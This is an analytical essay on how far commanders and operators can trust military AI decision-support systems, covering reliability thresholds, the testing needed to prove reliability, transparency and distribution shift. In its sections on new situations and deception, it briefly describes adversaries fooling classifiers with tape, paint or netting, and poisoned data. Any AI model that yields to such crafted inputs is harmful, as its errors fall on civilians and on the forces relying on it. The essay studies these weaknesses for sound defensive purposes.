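# Trust in Military AI Decision Systems: Proven Performance and Transparency About Workings and Uncertainty

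## What is a military AI decision system, and what does it mean to trust one?

A military AI decision system is software that helps people in an armed force decide things such as whether a vehicle on a screen is hostile, which of forty targets to strike first, or how to get a brigade across a river. It is usually called a decision support system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses a definition in which the software suggests solutions and a human expert accepts or rejects them. A weapon that selects and attacks targets without human approval is not a decision support system. The operator works with the output directly, usually at a screen, and the commander makes decisions based on it and answers for them. Trust matters because neither can usually redo the software's work before acting on it.

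*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the military use of AI decision systems back to the 1970s, when specialists built them from decision trees, long chains of if-then rules written by hand. Developers now increasingly train the software on large volumes of data, from which it learns patterns. This change made the systems far better with images, speech and text, but even their developers cannot read a trained network the way people could read the earlier rules.

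### What the systems do

The simplest task for a military AI decision system is classification. For example, a drone films a road, and an image-recognition model compares each frame with patterns learned from earlier images, draws a box around a vehicle and labels it "hostile", often with a confidence score. The operator looks at the same footage and confirms or rejects the label. The label is either right or wrong, and someone may later find out which.

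Other systems rank targets. Suppose a headquarters knows of forty enemy launchers, radars and depots and has missiles for ten. The software scores each target by, for instance, how much its loss would hurt the enemy and how soon it is likely to move, then sorts the list. The order depends on the weight somebody gave to each consideration, so an officer may accept every fact behind the ranking and still disagree with the order.

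Other systems draft plans. A commander states the mission, the forces available and the limits on them, and the software writes several courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army's research laboratory, is meant to cut that work from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. A plan has no correct answer to check it against, and the plans a commander rejects are never tried.

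The US Maven Smart System, the best-known system in use in 2026, does some of each. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes computer-vision models that mark possible targets with yellow boxes in live drone and satellite video, and an algorithm that proposes and ranks the forces available for a strike. Its language models help analysts develop courses of action. Maven had over 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). A month later the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants, and Ukraine runs Delta, GIS Arta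 and Kropyva, which pool battlefield sensor data and make recommendations from it, as Kahn and colleagues recount. Breaking Defense (2025) described the launch of Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to draft plans and run wargames of the alternatives.

All of these systems speed up a process that people still run. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the American process: a commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, a specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises, and planners turn the result into orders. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target, but the software reduces the time and staff needed. CSIS notes that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US corps with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war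 cell that had drawn on more than 2,000. Aunit of 20 cannot recheck all the work that the larger cell did by hand, so the result depends more on trust in the software.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Definitions of trust vary widely, but in *Trust in AI*, a study of military command, Balis and O'Neill (2022) find that most involve vulnerability. Trust, in this sense, is a person's willingness to depend on a system when an error would have bad consequences for them.

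Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system that make trust in it deserved. The obvious candidate is reliability, the share of uses, in stated conditions, in which the system does what it should. A reliability figure applies only to those conditions. A classifier that is right 98 times in 100 over desert in summer may do much worse over snow. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. Reliance is what a person does with the system's advice, whatever they say about trusting it.

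An invented case shows how much stated trust, reliance and reliability can differ. A sergeant in a targeting cell rates his trust in the vehicle classifier at 2 out of 7 on a questionnaire. That night he receives sixty labels in twenty minutes, which leaves him about twenty seconds for each. His opinion of the classifier has not changed, but he confirms 57 of the labels because following it is the only way to keep up. Investigators later establish that 48 of the sixty were correct, so he approved at least nine wrong labels. His stated trust was low, his reliance was 95 per cent, and the system's reliability that night was 80 per cent.

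Researchers measure all of these things and often call them all "trust". Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, list questionnaires, behavioural measures such as whether people take a system's advice, and recordings of brain activity. They treat trust as an attitude that affects behaviour. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, a study of senior US officers, defines it as the decision to use a technology in the belief that it will reliably perform as expected, which combines the attitude and the act. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) distinguishes people's trust in an expert from their intention to consult that expert again, because trust can influence reliance without being equivalent to it. The example of the sergeant is a reason to keep the two separate. If people in an experiment report more trust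 after a system is changed, that does not show that they will use it differently, let alone that they should.

### Performance trust and moral trust

People also trust for different reasons. A patient may trust a surgeon's skill but not her honesty. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) explains how the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman built a questionnaire around such differences. They collected 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", and asked people to place each one on a scale between trust that an agent can complete a task and trust that it will not put you at risk. They expected two clusters but found four: reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. In a follow-up, people sorted 32 such terms into bins with those names, plus a fifth bin for terms that didn't fit. Agreement on the top items in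 each bin ranged from 51 to 88 per cent.

The resulting questionnaire has sixteen items, four for each quality, which respondents rate from 0 to 7. The average of the reliable and capable items measures performance trust, or trust that a system is good at its task. The average of the sincere and ethical items measures moral trust. Respondents can also mark any item "Does Not Fit", since many people find it absurd to rate the integrity of an image classifier. They do so more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items.

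The split into two broad kinds has better support than the split into four qualities. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle (2019) gave 798 participants accounts of a robot whose behaviour changed for better or worse on one quality at a time. The answers best fitted two components, reliable-capable and ethical-sincere. Scores on the separate scales also tend to be correlated, often above 0.5. People may make fewer distinctions when they judge a particular machine than they can make when they talk about trust.

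The division matters for weapons because a system can merit one kind of trust without the other. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, imagines a targeting system that capably and reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but never takes into account whether civilians are nearby. A rival system that holds back when civilians are close will strike less reliably but may be more ethical. Wood concludes that it is a mistake to rank the two systems on a single scale of trustworthiness. If the task were defined to include sparing civilians, a system that ignored them would simply be unreliable, but somebody has to define the task, and whether that person took civilians seriously is still a question of moral trust.

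Some philosophers would not apply the word "trust" to machines, because a machine has no intentions and so cannot betray anyone. Balis and O'Neill avoid this objection by leaving motive out of their definition and treating trust only as an expectation of how the system will behave. They add that a soldier often trusts a combination of the system and the company that provides it. Performance trust can then apply to the software, and moral trust to the people behind it.

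Performance trust goes by many names in writing on military AI, which makes the field look more divided than it is. Lushenko lists five: "performance trust", "evaluative trust", "structured trust", "calibrated trust", and Heather Roff and David Danks's "predictability-based trust". In Ullman and Malle's *MDMT*, the 2019 version of the questionnaire, the term is "capacity trust". *Trust*, Law and Scheutz's (2019) survey of experiments with robots, distinguishes "performance-based" from "relation-based" trust. "Calibrated trust" can be confusing because Konaev and colleagues use calibration in a different, more useful sense, to mean the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. In that sense, even deep distrust is calibrated if the system is bad.

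### Three things a system can disclose

"Transparency" is similarly ambiguous. It covers disclosure of how a system reached its output, what data it used and how uncertain that output is, and a system can provide any one of these without the others. Balis and O'Neill make a similar distinction when they write that commanders need to trust a model's inputs, process and outputs.

In the hostile vehicle example, the software might disclose its workings by laying a coloured overlay on the image to mark the pixels that counted most towards the label. These might show the gun barrel, or they might show the mud around it, which would be a poor basis for the label. But the overlay is itself the product of a calculation, and it may not match what the classifier computed. How closely it matches is called the explanation's fidelity.

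The operator would also want to know about the data: which sensor took the picture and when, what records the system combined with it, and what sort of pictures the developers used in training. Even a perfect view of the system's workings would not expose an outdated record. According to Defense One, one such record still listed a school in Minab, Iran, as part of a military base before a missile struck the school in 2026.

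Uncertainty usually appears as stated confidence, the probability a system attaches to its own answer, such as 0.9 for the label "hostile". The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about ninety of a hundred labels at 0.9 are correct. People can only check this by comparing stated confidence with outcomes, and a system that was calibrated in testing may no longer be after a distribution shift.

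The word "transparent" can also mislead because it can mean sincere. In a later version of their questionnaire, Malle and Ullman renamed the sincere scale "transparent", after 92 people had sorted trust-related terms into groups and given the relevant group names like "honest" and "candid". The scale belongs to the moral side of trust and describes a trait of character, which an overlay of coloured pixels doesn't have. An operator may well, however, read openness about the workings as a sign that whoever built the system acted in good faith.

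### Two ways to misplace trust

Automation bias is following a system's advice when one could have seen that it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. Confirming "hostile" over clear footage of a bus is an error of commission, while missing a launcher in plain view because the classifier drew no box around it is an error of omission. Not every wrong label the sergeant confirmed counts as bias, since some may have looked right to any trained observer. It is also debatable what he could have seen in twenty seconds.

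Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting a system's advice when it is right or better than one's own judgment. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what the researchers describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system. More trust is therefore a poor goal in itself, because a measure that raises trust regardless of whether the system is right will tend to reduce algorithm aversion but increase automation bias.

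### Performance or disclosure

Some argue that trust in these systems should rest on performance. In their view, people should depend on a system only once it has a record of near-absolute reliability across the situations in which they will use it, and they then have little need to know how it works. Others argue that transparency can justify trust. If people can see how a system reached an answer, what data it used and how uncertain the answer is, they can reasonably depend on it even if it errs fairly often, because they can tell which answers to accept.

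The sergeant's classifier got 48 of 60 labels right, which fails the performance test. But suppose it had marked 40 of its labels as high-confidence, and 39 of those were right, compared with only 9 of the other 20. A sergeant who knew this could confirm the 40 high-confidence labels and pass the other 20 to someone with more time. A defender of the performance view would object that only a record of past labels and outcomes could show him whether the confidence marks are reliable.

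## Why might trust require near-absolute reliability in every situation?

The sergeant with the vehicle classifier sees a label but not the reason for it. On the performance view, he should go by how often the classifier has been right, and in war that figure has to be very close to 100 per cent. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A user who cannot see why a system acts can trust only its record.
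2. A record supports trust only in situations like the ones in it.
3. War keeps producing new situations.
4. Errors in war are grave, so a user needs to be very sure of an answer before acting on it.
5. Users should therefore trust the system only if it is almost never wrong, in new situations as well as familiar ones.

Armed forces have good reason to doubt whether a system's past performance will carry over to new situations. Developers can easily get pictures of pedestrians and streetlights from many angles, but not of Chinese or Russian missile launchers, so they increasingly train military software on artificial images. Tucker (2021), in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, described a US Air Force algorithm that was right about 25 per cent of the time in one exercise, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

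Armies learn slowly from using a decision system in war, because they fight rarely and the results of a decision may come late and have many other causes. Financial firms, as Balis and O'Neill point out, get frequent feedback on their software from trading. Simulation can give armies more trials. ARTUµ, software that the US Air Force flew on a U-2 spy plane in 2020, went through more than a million simulated runs in just over a month. But simulations of conditions the programmers expected may include none of the situations an enemy would create.

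Adversaries are the best reason to accept the premise about new situations. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks describes "passive hacking", in which an adversary changes a system's inputs without touching its software. For example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's vision system read it as a speed limit sign. Danks expects adversaries to work hard to create such situations, because every system is vulnerable to some. Because the enemy chooses situations in which the system fails, the surprises of war are worse than random changes in weather and terrain.

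### Do commanders ask for this?

Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in May 2026 that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that people must have confidence it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", as SecurityWeek reported. That comes close to requiring near-absolute reliability. He also made a point about new situations, saying that no algorithm perfectly models a "black swan", according to Breaking Defense's *'Have to be very careful'* (2026).

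Bradley probably did not mean "only where we intend" literally, which would rule out even a single stray strike. White and Schogol (2026), in *AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'*, report that he compared AI to a sling, whose user had to be confident that the stone would hit its target. But slingers sometimes miss. He gave no reliability figure, and he said that the military's existing trials and standards would still apply. He seems to want soldiers to have the same confidence in AI that they have in their other weapons.

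The people who approve equipment may be stricter than commanders. In Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*, Ryan Close, an official at the US Army's night vision laboratory, said that those who certify a system as safe hesitate to accept risk "without being able to understand every contingency". He added that AI always leaves some contingencies that are almost impossible to test, and certainly impossible on a limited budget and schedule. If the approvers kept to that standard, they would approve very little AI. Close thought the Army faced a difficult choice about whether to relax its testing rules, partly because its adversaries might not wait.

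### Thin trust and thick trust

Heather Roff and David Danks developed a version of this argument about autonomous weapons. In their undated slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they distinguish two things soldiers mean by trust. "Thin" trust is knowing what something will do. It rests on predictable, reliable behaviour and holds only in known contexts. "Thick" trust is knowing why someone acts as they do, and it extends to contexts new to both parties.

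Soldiers need only thin trust in equipment, because a rifle has no reasons for what it does and jams for purely mechanical causes. But soldiers need thick trust in one another, because battlefields change fast and no training can include every case. A soldier who knows that her comrade will not leave a wounded man behind can guess what he will do in a village that neither of them has seen, even if she has no record of his behaviour in such villages.

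Roff and Danks consider weapons that would select and attack targets without an operator, adapt to changes in context and make their own plans. Such a weapon may do something new even in a familiar setting, so a soldier cannot be sure what it will do. It also has no human beliefs or desires, so she cannot interpret its actions as she would a comrade's. Roff and Danks therefore describe a paradox in which more autonomy brings less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. The ability to adapt makes the machine useful in new situations but also harder to predict. In the Increment interview, Danks gives the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who gives the order doesn't know how the robot will move through the room or whom it will count as hostile.

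The paradox concerns how much trust soldiers have reason to place in a system. The trust they feel may move in the opposite direction, since people already tend to overtrust highly complex systems, according to CSET's *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams*. Soldiers could then place more trust in a more autonomous weapon even though they have less reason to.

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, think no weapon that merits the word "autonomous" will be predictable enough in war for thin trust. They do not conclude that autonomous weapons must be almost perfectly reliable. Instead, they think soldiers would need thick trust, based on an understanding of the weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions. In 2018, Roff and Danks saw no way to get that trust under existing methods of buying, training and deployment. The slides propose three changes and suggest that all three may be needed.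 A specialist handler could accompany the weapon, as one does with military animals. The whole unit could train with it, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Developers and buyers could also change how they work so that everyone involved understands the weapon and its uses.

The argument for near-absolute reliability starts from Roff and Danks's claim that soldiers cannot have thick trust in a machine, but sets a higher standard for thin trust. If users can have only thin trust, meaning that they know what the system will do, they need to know it in every situation.

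How much of this applies to decision support systems depends on the task. A vehicle classifier is closer to the rifle because it makes no plans and its operator can look at the same footage. Software that drafts courses of action is closer to the machines that worry Roff and Danks because it can produce something unexpected from a familiar request. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) accepts a reliability standard for classifiers but not for planning software. In both cases, a person decides whether to act on the output and can supply some of the missing "why", though not much in the sergeant's twenty seconds.

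### How reliable would the system have to be?

The premise about grave errors can be turned into a number. Let B be the benefit of a correct action, such as destroying an enemy launcher, and let C be the cost of a wrong one, such as destroying a bus. Count doing nothing as zero. If the probability that the system is right is p, then acting on its answer is worth, on average,

pB − (1 − p)C.

This is above zero only when p is greater than C/(B + C). The required probability depends on how many times worse the error is than the success is good:

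| Cost of a wrong action | Required probability of being right | Average errors in 1,000 uses at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.8 | 200 |
| 9B | 0.9 | 100 |
| 99B | 0.99 | 10 |
| 999B | 0.999 | 1 |

The sergeant's classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, so it is worth following only if a wrong strike is less than four times as bad as a correct strike is good. Few people would accept that ratio when a wrong strike kills a busload of civilians and a correct one destroys a single truck. Anyone who judges the deaths to be about a thousand times as bad as destroying the truck is good would need the classifier to be right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

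The required probability also depends on the benefit, because B includes whatever harm the action prevents. Suppose the harm from an error is 999B when the target is a launcher parked in a shed. If the same launcher is about to fire on a crowded barracks, and destroying it is worth ten times as much, the required probability falls from 0.999 to about 0.99. So the formula doesn't support one standard of reliability for all military AI. Where an error only wastes a cheap interceptor, a system that is right slightly more than half the time could be worth using.

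The probability p is for the answer in front of the user, and it may differ from the system's average. If an error does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the sergeant's classifier falls short of the required 0.9 overall, but its high-confidence labels, 97.5 per cent of which were right, exceed it.

Even a system with a low error rate is likely to make a mistake if it is used often enough. If its errors are independent, a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error in 1,000 uses (1 − 0.999^1,000). Keeping that chance below 5 per cent would require no more than about one error in 19,500 uses.

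US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They add that Project Maven reports a capacity of 5,000 targets a day, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If each strike had relied on one answer from a system that was right 99.9 per cent of the time, about 13 would have been mistakes.

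These alarming totals don't by themselves raise the standard, because the formula already counts the harm from every error. Suppose a system is right 99.95 per cent of the time and an error does 999B of harm. Over 1,000 uses there is a 39 per cent chance of at least one error, but the average result is a net gain of 500B. The accumulated risk matters in its own right if one error does damage that later successes cannot make up for, for instance if a single strike on a hospital breaks up an alliance. It also matters to anyone who has promised no errors at all, and Bradley's "only" would be such a promise if he meant it literally.

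Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A classifier that mistakes muddy buses for troop carriers will keep making that mistake, and Wood warns that networked systems can spread one mistake across many weapons. If the average stays at one error in 1,000 uses but errors come ten at a time, the chance of any error in a given 1,000 uses drops to about 10 per cent. The system would work perfectly on most days and build up an excellent record before ten strikes went wrong together.

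### Could familiarity replace the record?

Wood argues that trust doesn't require transparency, since we trust other people without seeing how their minds work. If an opaque targeting system is tested in many conditions and always works as intended, its users can reasonably call it capable and reliable. They might even call it ethical if it holds back whenever a target is unclear or civilian losses would be high. This is a good reply to the claim that trust requires transparency, but it does little to answer the demand for near-absolute reliability, because the system in Wood's example never fails.

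Wood's comparison with working dogs more directly challenges the premise that users can judge a system only by its record. Handlers cannot see into a dog's mind, and the dog may disobey them, but they learn to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals act as they do. Pilots and tank commanders similarly sense when something is wrong with their machines. Wood therefore proposes that an AI system's future handlers be present while developers train it. They would learn what data went into it, watch it make mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide when to "take off the leash" and be responsible for the result.

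This is the handler that Roff and Danks proposed, with the role described much more fully. It is debatable whether the handler gives users anything other than a record, since a handler's feel for a system comes from having watched it and could be called a very detailed record held in memory. Wood also concedes that even people who know a system well cannot be sure how it will behave in a new environment. The proposal therefore doesn't refute the premise about records or the one about new situations.

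An AI system need not be right in every situation if its handler can refuse to use it and reliably does so in situations it can't cope with. Soldiers already treat their other weapons this way. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, points out that a rifle which rarely jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, and less often there if a trained marine keeps clearing out the sand. Anti-radiation missiles generally home in on the strongest radio source in their field of view and cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. A crew that fires one where both are operating has misused a predictable weapon. Wood concludes that no weapon is dependable in every environment, and that a weapon's reliability depends on who is using it and where.

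This is a strong objection to the words "in every situation", but it is weaker as a practical answer for AI, because the handler has to recognise a situation as new. A handler can see desert sand, but might hardly notice the camera angle or pattern of paint that defeats a classifier. Wood accepts that AI systems and dogs fail for different reasons: dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, and AI systems because of programming errors, poisoned data or electronic attack. A frightened dog usually looks frightened, whereas a misled classifier's output may look normal. Wood reports no experiment on whether handlers can predict an AI system's failures, and a handler who has seen none for months may stop looking for them. The number of users is also a problem, since Maven's 100,000 users cannot all have been present for its training.

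Trust can also come through other people. When the French Army brought in machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence in them. The army then made each machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed, and confidence returned. Balis and O'Neill, who describe this case, call this transitive trust, and say that British decision support systems benefit from it because their few users often know the developers. They expect this trust to fade as such systems spread. Oversight can also support trust. Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* that US service members' trust in working with AI depends partly on regulation, along with technical specifications and perceived effectiveness.

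So users do trust systems on grounds other than a record, and the first premise is false as a description of soldiers. It is more plausible as a claim about what makes trust deserved. The supervisor's jump gave the paratroopers reason to think that the packing was sound and that he would take care to keep it sound. It gave them no evidence of how the parachutes would behave in conditions he had never jumped in.

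### Is it enough to beat the person it replaces?

Brig. Gen. Richard Ross Coffman, who led the US Army's work on future armoured vehicles, wanted automation to be at least "as good as a human". He told an AI conference held by the Association of the US Army that this standard is less demanding than it sounds, because a human behind a gunsight picks up only 80 to 85 per cent of what is there, Breaking Defense reported. Balis and O'Neill warn more broadly against holding technology to an impossibly high standard, since commanders have trusted fallible people for millennia.

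A defender of this comparative standard can agree that errors are grave and still deny that they require near-perfection. If the alternative is a tired gunner who makes more errors, refusing to use the machine means more people die.

If a force is going to act in any case, it should use a machine that outperforms its human crew. The choice is less clear when the force could hold its fire. Suppose a crew is right about 85 per cent of the vehicles it calls hostile and a classifier is right about 90 per cent, and that a correct strike brings a benefit of B while a wrong one does 99B of harm. Over 100 strikes, the crew's 85 successes and 15 errors come to a net loss of 1,400B, and the classifier's 90 successes and 10 errors come to a net loss of 900B. The classifier is better than the crew, but not firing would be better than either. Outperforming a human therefore shows that the machine should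 replace the human, but not that anyone should act on its reports.

The comparison also has to involve the same kind of error. Coffman's figure is for targets that gunners failed to spot, and a gunner who misses a fifth of the tanks may hardly ever mistake a bus for a tank. A single gunner is also not always the right comparison, because a targeting system may replace a procedure in which several people check each other's work, and that procedure could be far more accurate than any of them alone.

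Faster strikes can also cancel out gains in reliability. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo of the opening strikes on Iran at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If software halves the share of strikes that go wrong but doubles the number of strikes, the same number of people die by mistake each day. A commander may still accept that because the war might end sooner.

Some tasks have no human performance to compare a system with. Breaking Defense reported that the US Army's General Murray asked whether a person could make 100 separate decisions to engage a swarm of 100 or more incoming drones. The demand for near-absolute reliability looks plainly wrong in this case. B is large because the alternative is to let most of the drones through, and C is small because shooting at the wrong one usually just wastes ammunition.

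By the comparative standard, the argument for near-absolute reliability therefore fails for tasks like drone defence, and human performance is a poor reason to reject a machine that does better. For strikes that could kill civilians and that a commander could call off, the high threshold still applies, to human judgment as well as to machines. A machine that beat gunners on a test range has been shown to beat them only in those conditions. Balis and O'Neill think that machines still lack the human mind's flexibility and sense of what is relevant, so people could outperform machines in the new situations that worry defenders of near-absolute reliability.

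### Can people trust a system partly?

Christina Balis rejects the conclusion. In Shephard's *Armies need to build more trust in AI, experts say*, she says that trust is "rarely absolute" and that it is unrealistic to expect 100 per cent at any point.

Balis's paper with Paul O'Neill divides trust into five "trust points": the purpose for which a force uses AI, the data that go in, how the system processes them, the outputs, and the wider organisation around the system. Overall trust is the product of the five, so it is zero if trust in any one is zero. Otherwise, trust in each can vary as long as the product stays positive. An excellent record mainly supports trust in the outputs. A commander might accept that the outputs are nearly always right and still refuse to use the system because he objects to its purpose, or because his headquarters has no way to catch its mistakes.

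The scheme challenges the idea that trust rests on the record alone, but it isn't obviously more lenient. Balis and O'Neill put no numbers on the five trust points, but if their multiplication is taken literally, a score of 0.9 on each would give an overall score of only 0.59. They also say little about how much trust a given decision requires, beyond noting that it is a lot where lives are at stake, so the threshold of C/(B + C) is unchanged. A commander who only partly trusts a system must still decide whether or not to launch a missile.

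However, he can trust a system for some decisions and not for others, and refusing to do so has drawbacks. NASA made little use of the autonomy built into its early Mars rovers because it feared the consequences of a failure, so large teams of engineers micromanaged the rovers from Earth. NASA had enough people and time to do this, but an army under fire often does not.

Balis and O'Neill also propose "continuing trustworthiness", modelled on the regular checks that keep an aircraft airworthy. The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI similarly require assessment throughout a system's life, according to *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a teaching card on military ethics. Such checks keep the record up to date, so fewer situations count as new. But they can't help with a trick the enemy is trying for the first time, and it is unclear whether any number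 of trials could establish a figure like 99.9 per cent.

Balis and O'Neill suggest that the software could monitor itself and alert the operator when its inputs start to differ from what it has seen before. If such alarms worked, the system would not have to be right in every situation, because a person could take over in unfamiliar ones. Danks is doubtful. He told Increment that researchers are very good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but that these systems are not necessarily good at identifying which context they are in. The Air Force algorithm with 90 per cent confidence and 25 per cent accuracy gave no useful warning. The alarm itself would also need near-absolute reliability, because an operator who has learned to rely on it will be least careful in the new situations that it misses.

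## Can testing show that a system is that reliable?

Testers can show that a vehicle classifier is right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, which is the threshold C/(B + C) when the harm of a wrong strike (C) is 999 times the benefit of a correct one (B). They need about 3,000 trials without an error, and a computer can process that many stored images in minutes. But the result holds only for the version tested and in conditions like those of the test, and both change quickly in war.

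### The number of trials

Let r be the share of trials that a classifier gets right in the long run. If the trials are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is r^n. A classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials without an error, so a clean run of 100 is poor evidence that it is any better than that. To claim a reliability of r with 95 per cent confidence, testers need a run so long that a system no better than r would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing it cleanly. So r^n must be no more than 0.05, and taking logarithms gives

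n = ln(0.05)/ln(r),

rounded up to a whole number.

| Reliability claimed | Trials needed, with no errors | Estimate from the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 30,000 |

The rule of three approximates n, the number of error-free trials needed, as 3 divided by the error rate, 1 − r. It holds because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(r) is about −(1 − r) when r is close to 1. Conversely, n trials without an error support an error rate of at most about 3/n.

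Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, takes ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level increases the number by less. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, applies the same formula to bugs that appear in 1 per cent of runs and gets 458 runs for 99 per cent confidence, against 299 for 95 per cent. A single error during the test raises the number of trials needed to show 99.9 per cent reliability from 2,995 to about 4,740.

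The 95 per cent describes the test, not the probability that the system is reliable enough. That probability also depends on what the assessors had reason to believe before the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) shows that the failure-free mileage a driverless car needs varies with the assessors' prior confidence in it. Sound knowledge of how engineers built a system can therefore replace some of the trials.

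Showing that a classifier is reliable in every kind of situation takes far more testing than showing that it is reliable on average. If there are 20 kinds of situation, such as snow, fog or forest, and the classifier must reach 99.9 per cent in each, testers need 20 × 2,995 = 59,900 trials without an error. Spreading 2,995 trials over all 20 kinds would give each about 150, and 150 trials without an error support a claim of only 98 per cent. A classifier that was wrong 2 per cent of the time in snow and never wrong elsewhere would still average 99.9 per cent if the 20 kinds were equally common, but a brigade fighting in snow all winter would get only 98 per cent.

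### What counts as a trial

The formula requires independent trials with the same chance of error each time, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) assumes partly for convenience. Military data often do not meet these conditions. The first algorithms from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind Maven Smart System, assessed drone video one frame at a time, as the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson explained in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). At 30 frames a second, 2,995 frames last about 100 seconds and may all show the same truck, so testers who counted each frame as a trial could have evidence about only that truck.

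Testers also need correct labels to compare with the classifier's answers. Manson, who wrote a history of Maven, told The Wire China that the programme first relied on volunteers from the armed services to label its images. Their work was inconsistent, and some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the pictures. If 1 per cent of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to make about 30 errors in 2,995 trials.

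Finally, the trials have to resemble the conditions of use. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army tested its Patriot missile system against aircraft with a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated tracks (Razin and Alexander, *Developing AI Trust*, 2024). Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had lacked, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, killing three people. Even if the conditions had matched, tests on that scale would probably have missed such a rare error. A system that wrongly engages one friendly aircraft in 10,000 has a 95 per cent chance of getting through 500 trials without a mistake.

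### When conditions change

The experimental US Air Force program that was right about 25 per cent of the time in 2021 shows how far performance can fall under distribution shift. It did well in perfect conditions. Its data first came from a sensor with a slanting view, used to search for one surface-to-surface missile, and then from another sensor, almost directly overhead, used to search for several. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, who described the test in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. The program's stated confidence was 90 per cent, so it was poorly calibrated as well as inaccurate. Because the sensor, the angle and the task all changed at once, the result does not show which change caused the drop.

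Systems in the field have done as badly. Maven's models were right about 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book. In Ukraine in 2022, Manson told The Wire China, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* puts Maven's accuracy below 30 per cent even in some desert areas, such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly.

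Most of these figures come from one reporter's work, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. They also mostly describe older versions. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but gives no accuracy figure. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, according to former officials, the AI systems in the 2026 war with Iran largely performed as programmed. But a system can perform as programmed at almost any error rate, since a classifier that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier is still running as programmed.

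Recent work on ships suggests that more data do not quickly solve the problem. In 2023 the US began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. The resulting algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told The Wire China that their accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". Some rely on a single camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can disrupt tracking.

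Scarce images limit testing as well as training, because testers need pictures that the developers have not already used. Suppose a force has 50 usable pictures of a new enemy launcher. Even a classifier that gets all 50 right has shown results that support a reliability of only about 94 per cent. Testers can add artificial images, but they must then show that success on artificial images predicts success on real ones.

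Deception is even harder to test for. The formula assumes randomly drawn cases, but an enemy chooses which cases the system sees. A classifier that fails on one ordinary picture in 1,000 could fail on nearly every vehicle once the enemy learns what those failures have in common and copies it with paint or netting. Testing on 30,000 ordinary pictures gives almost no indication of how long the enemy will take to do this.

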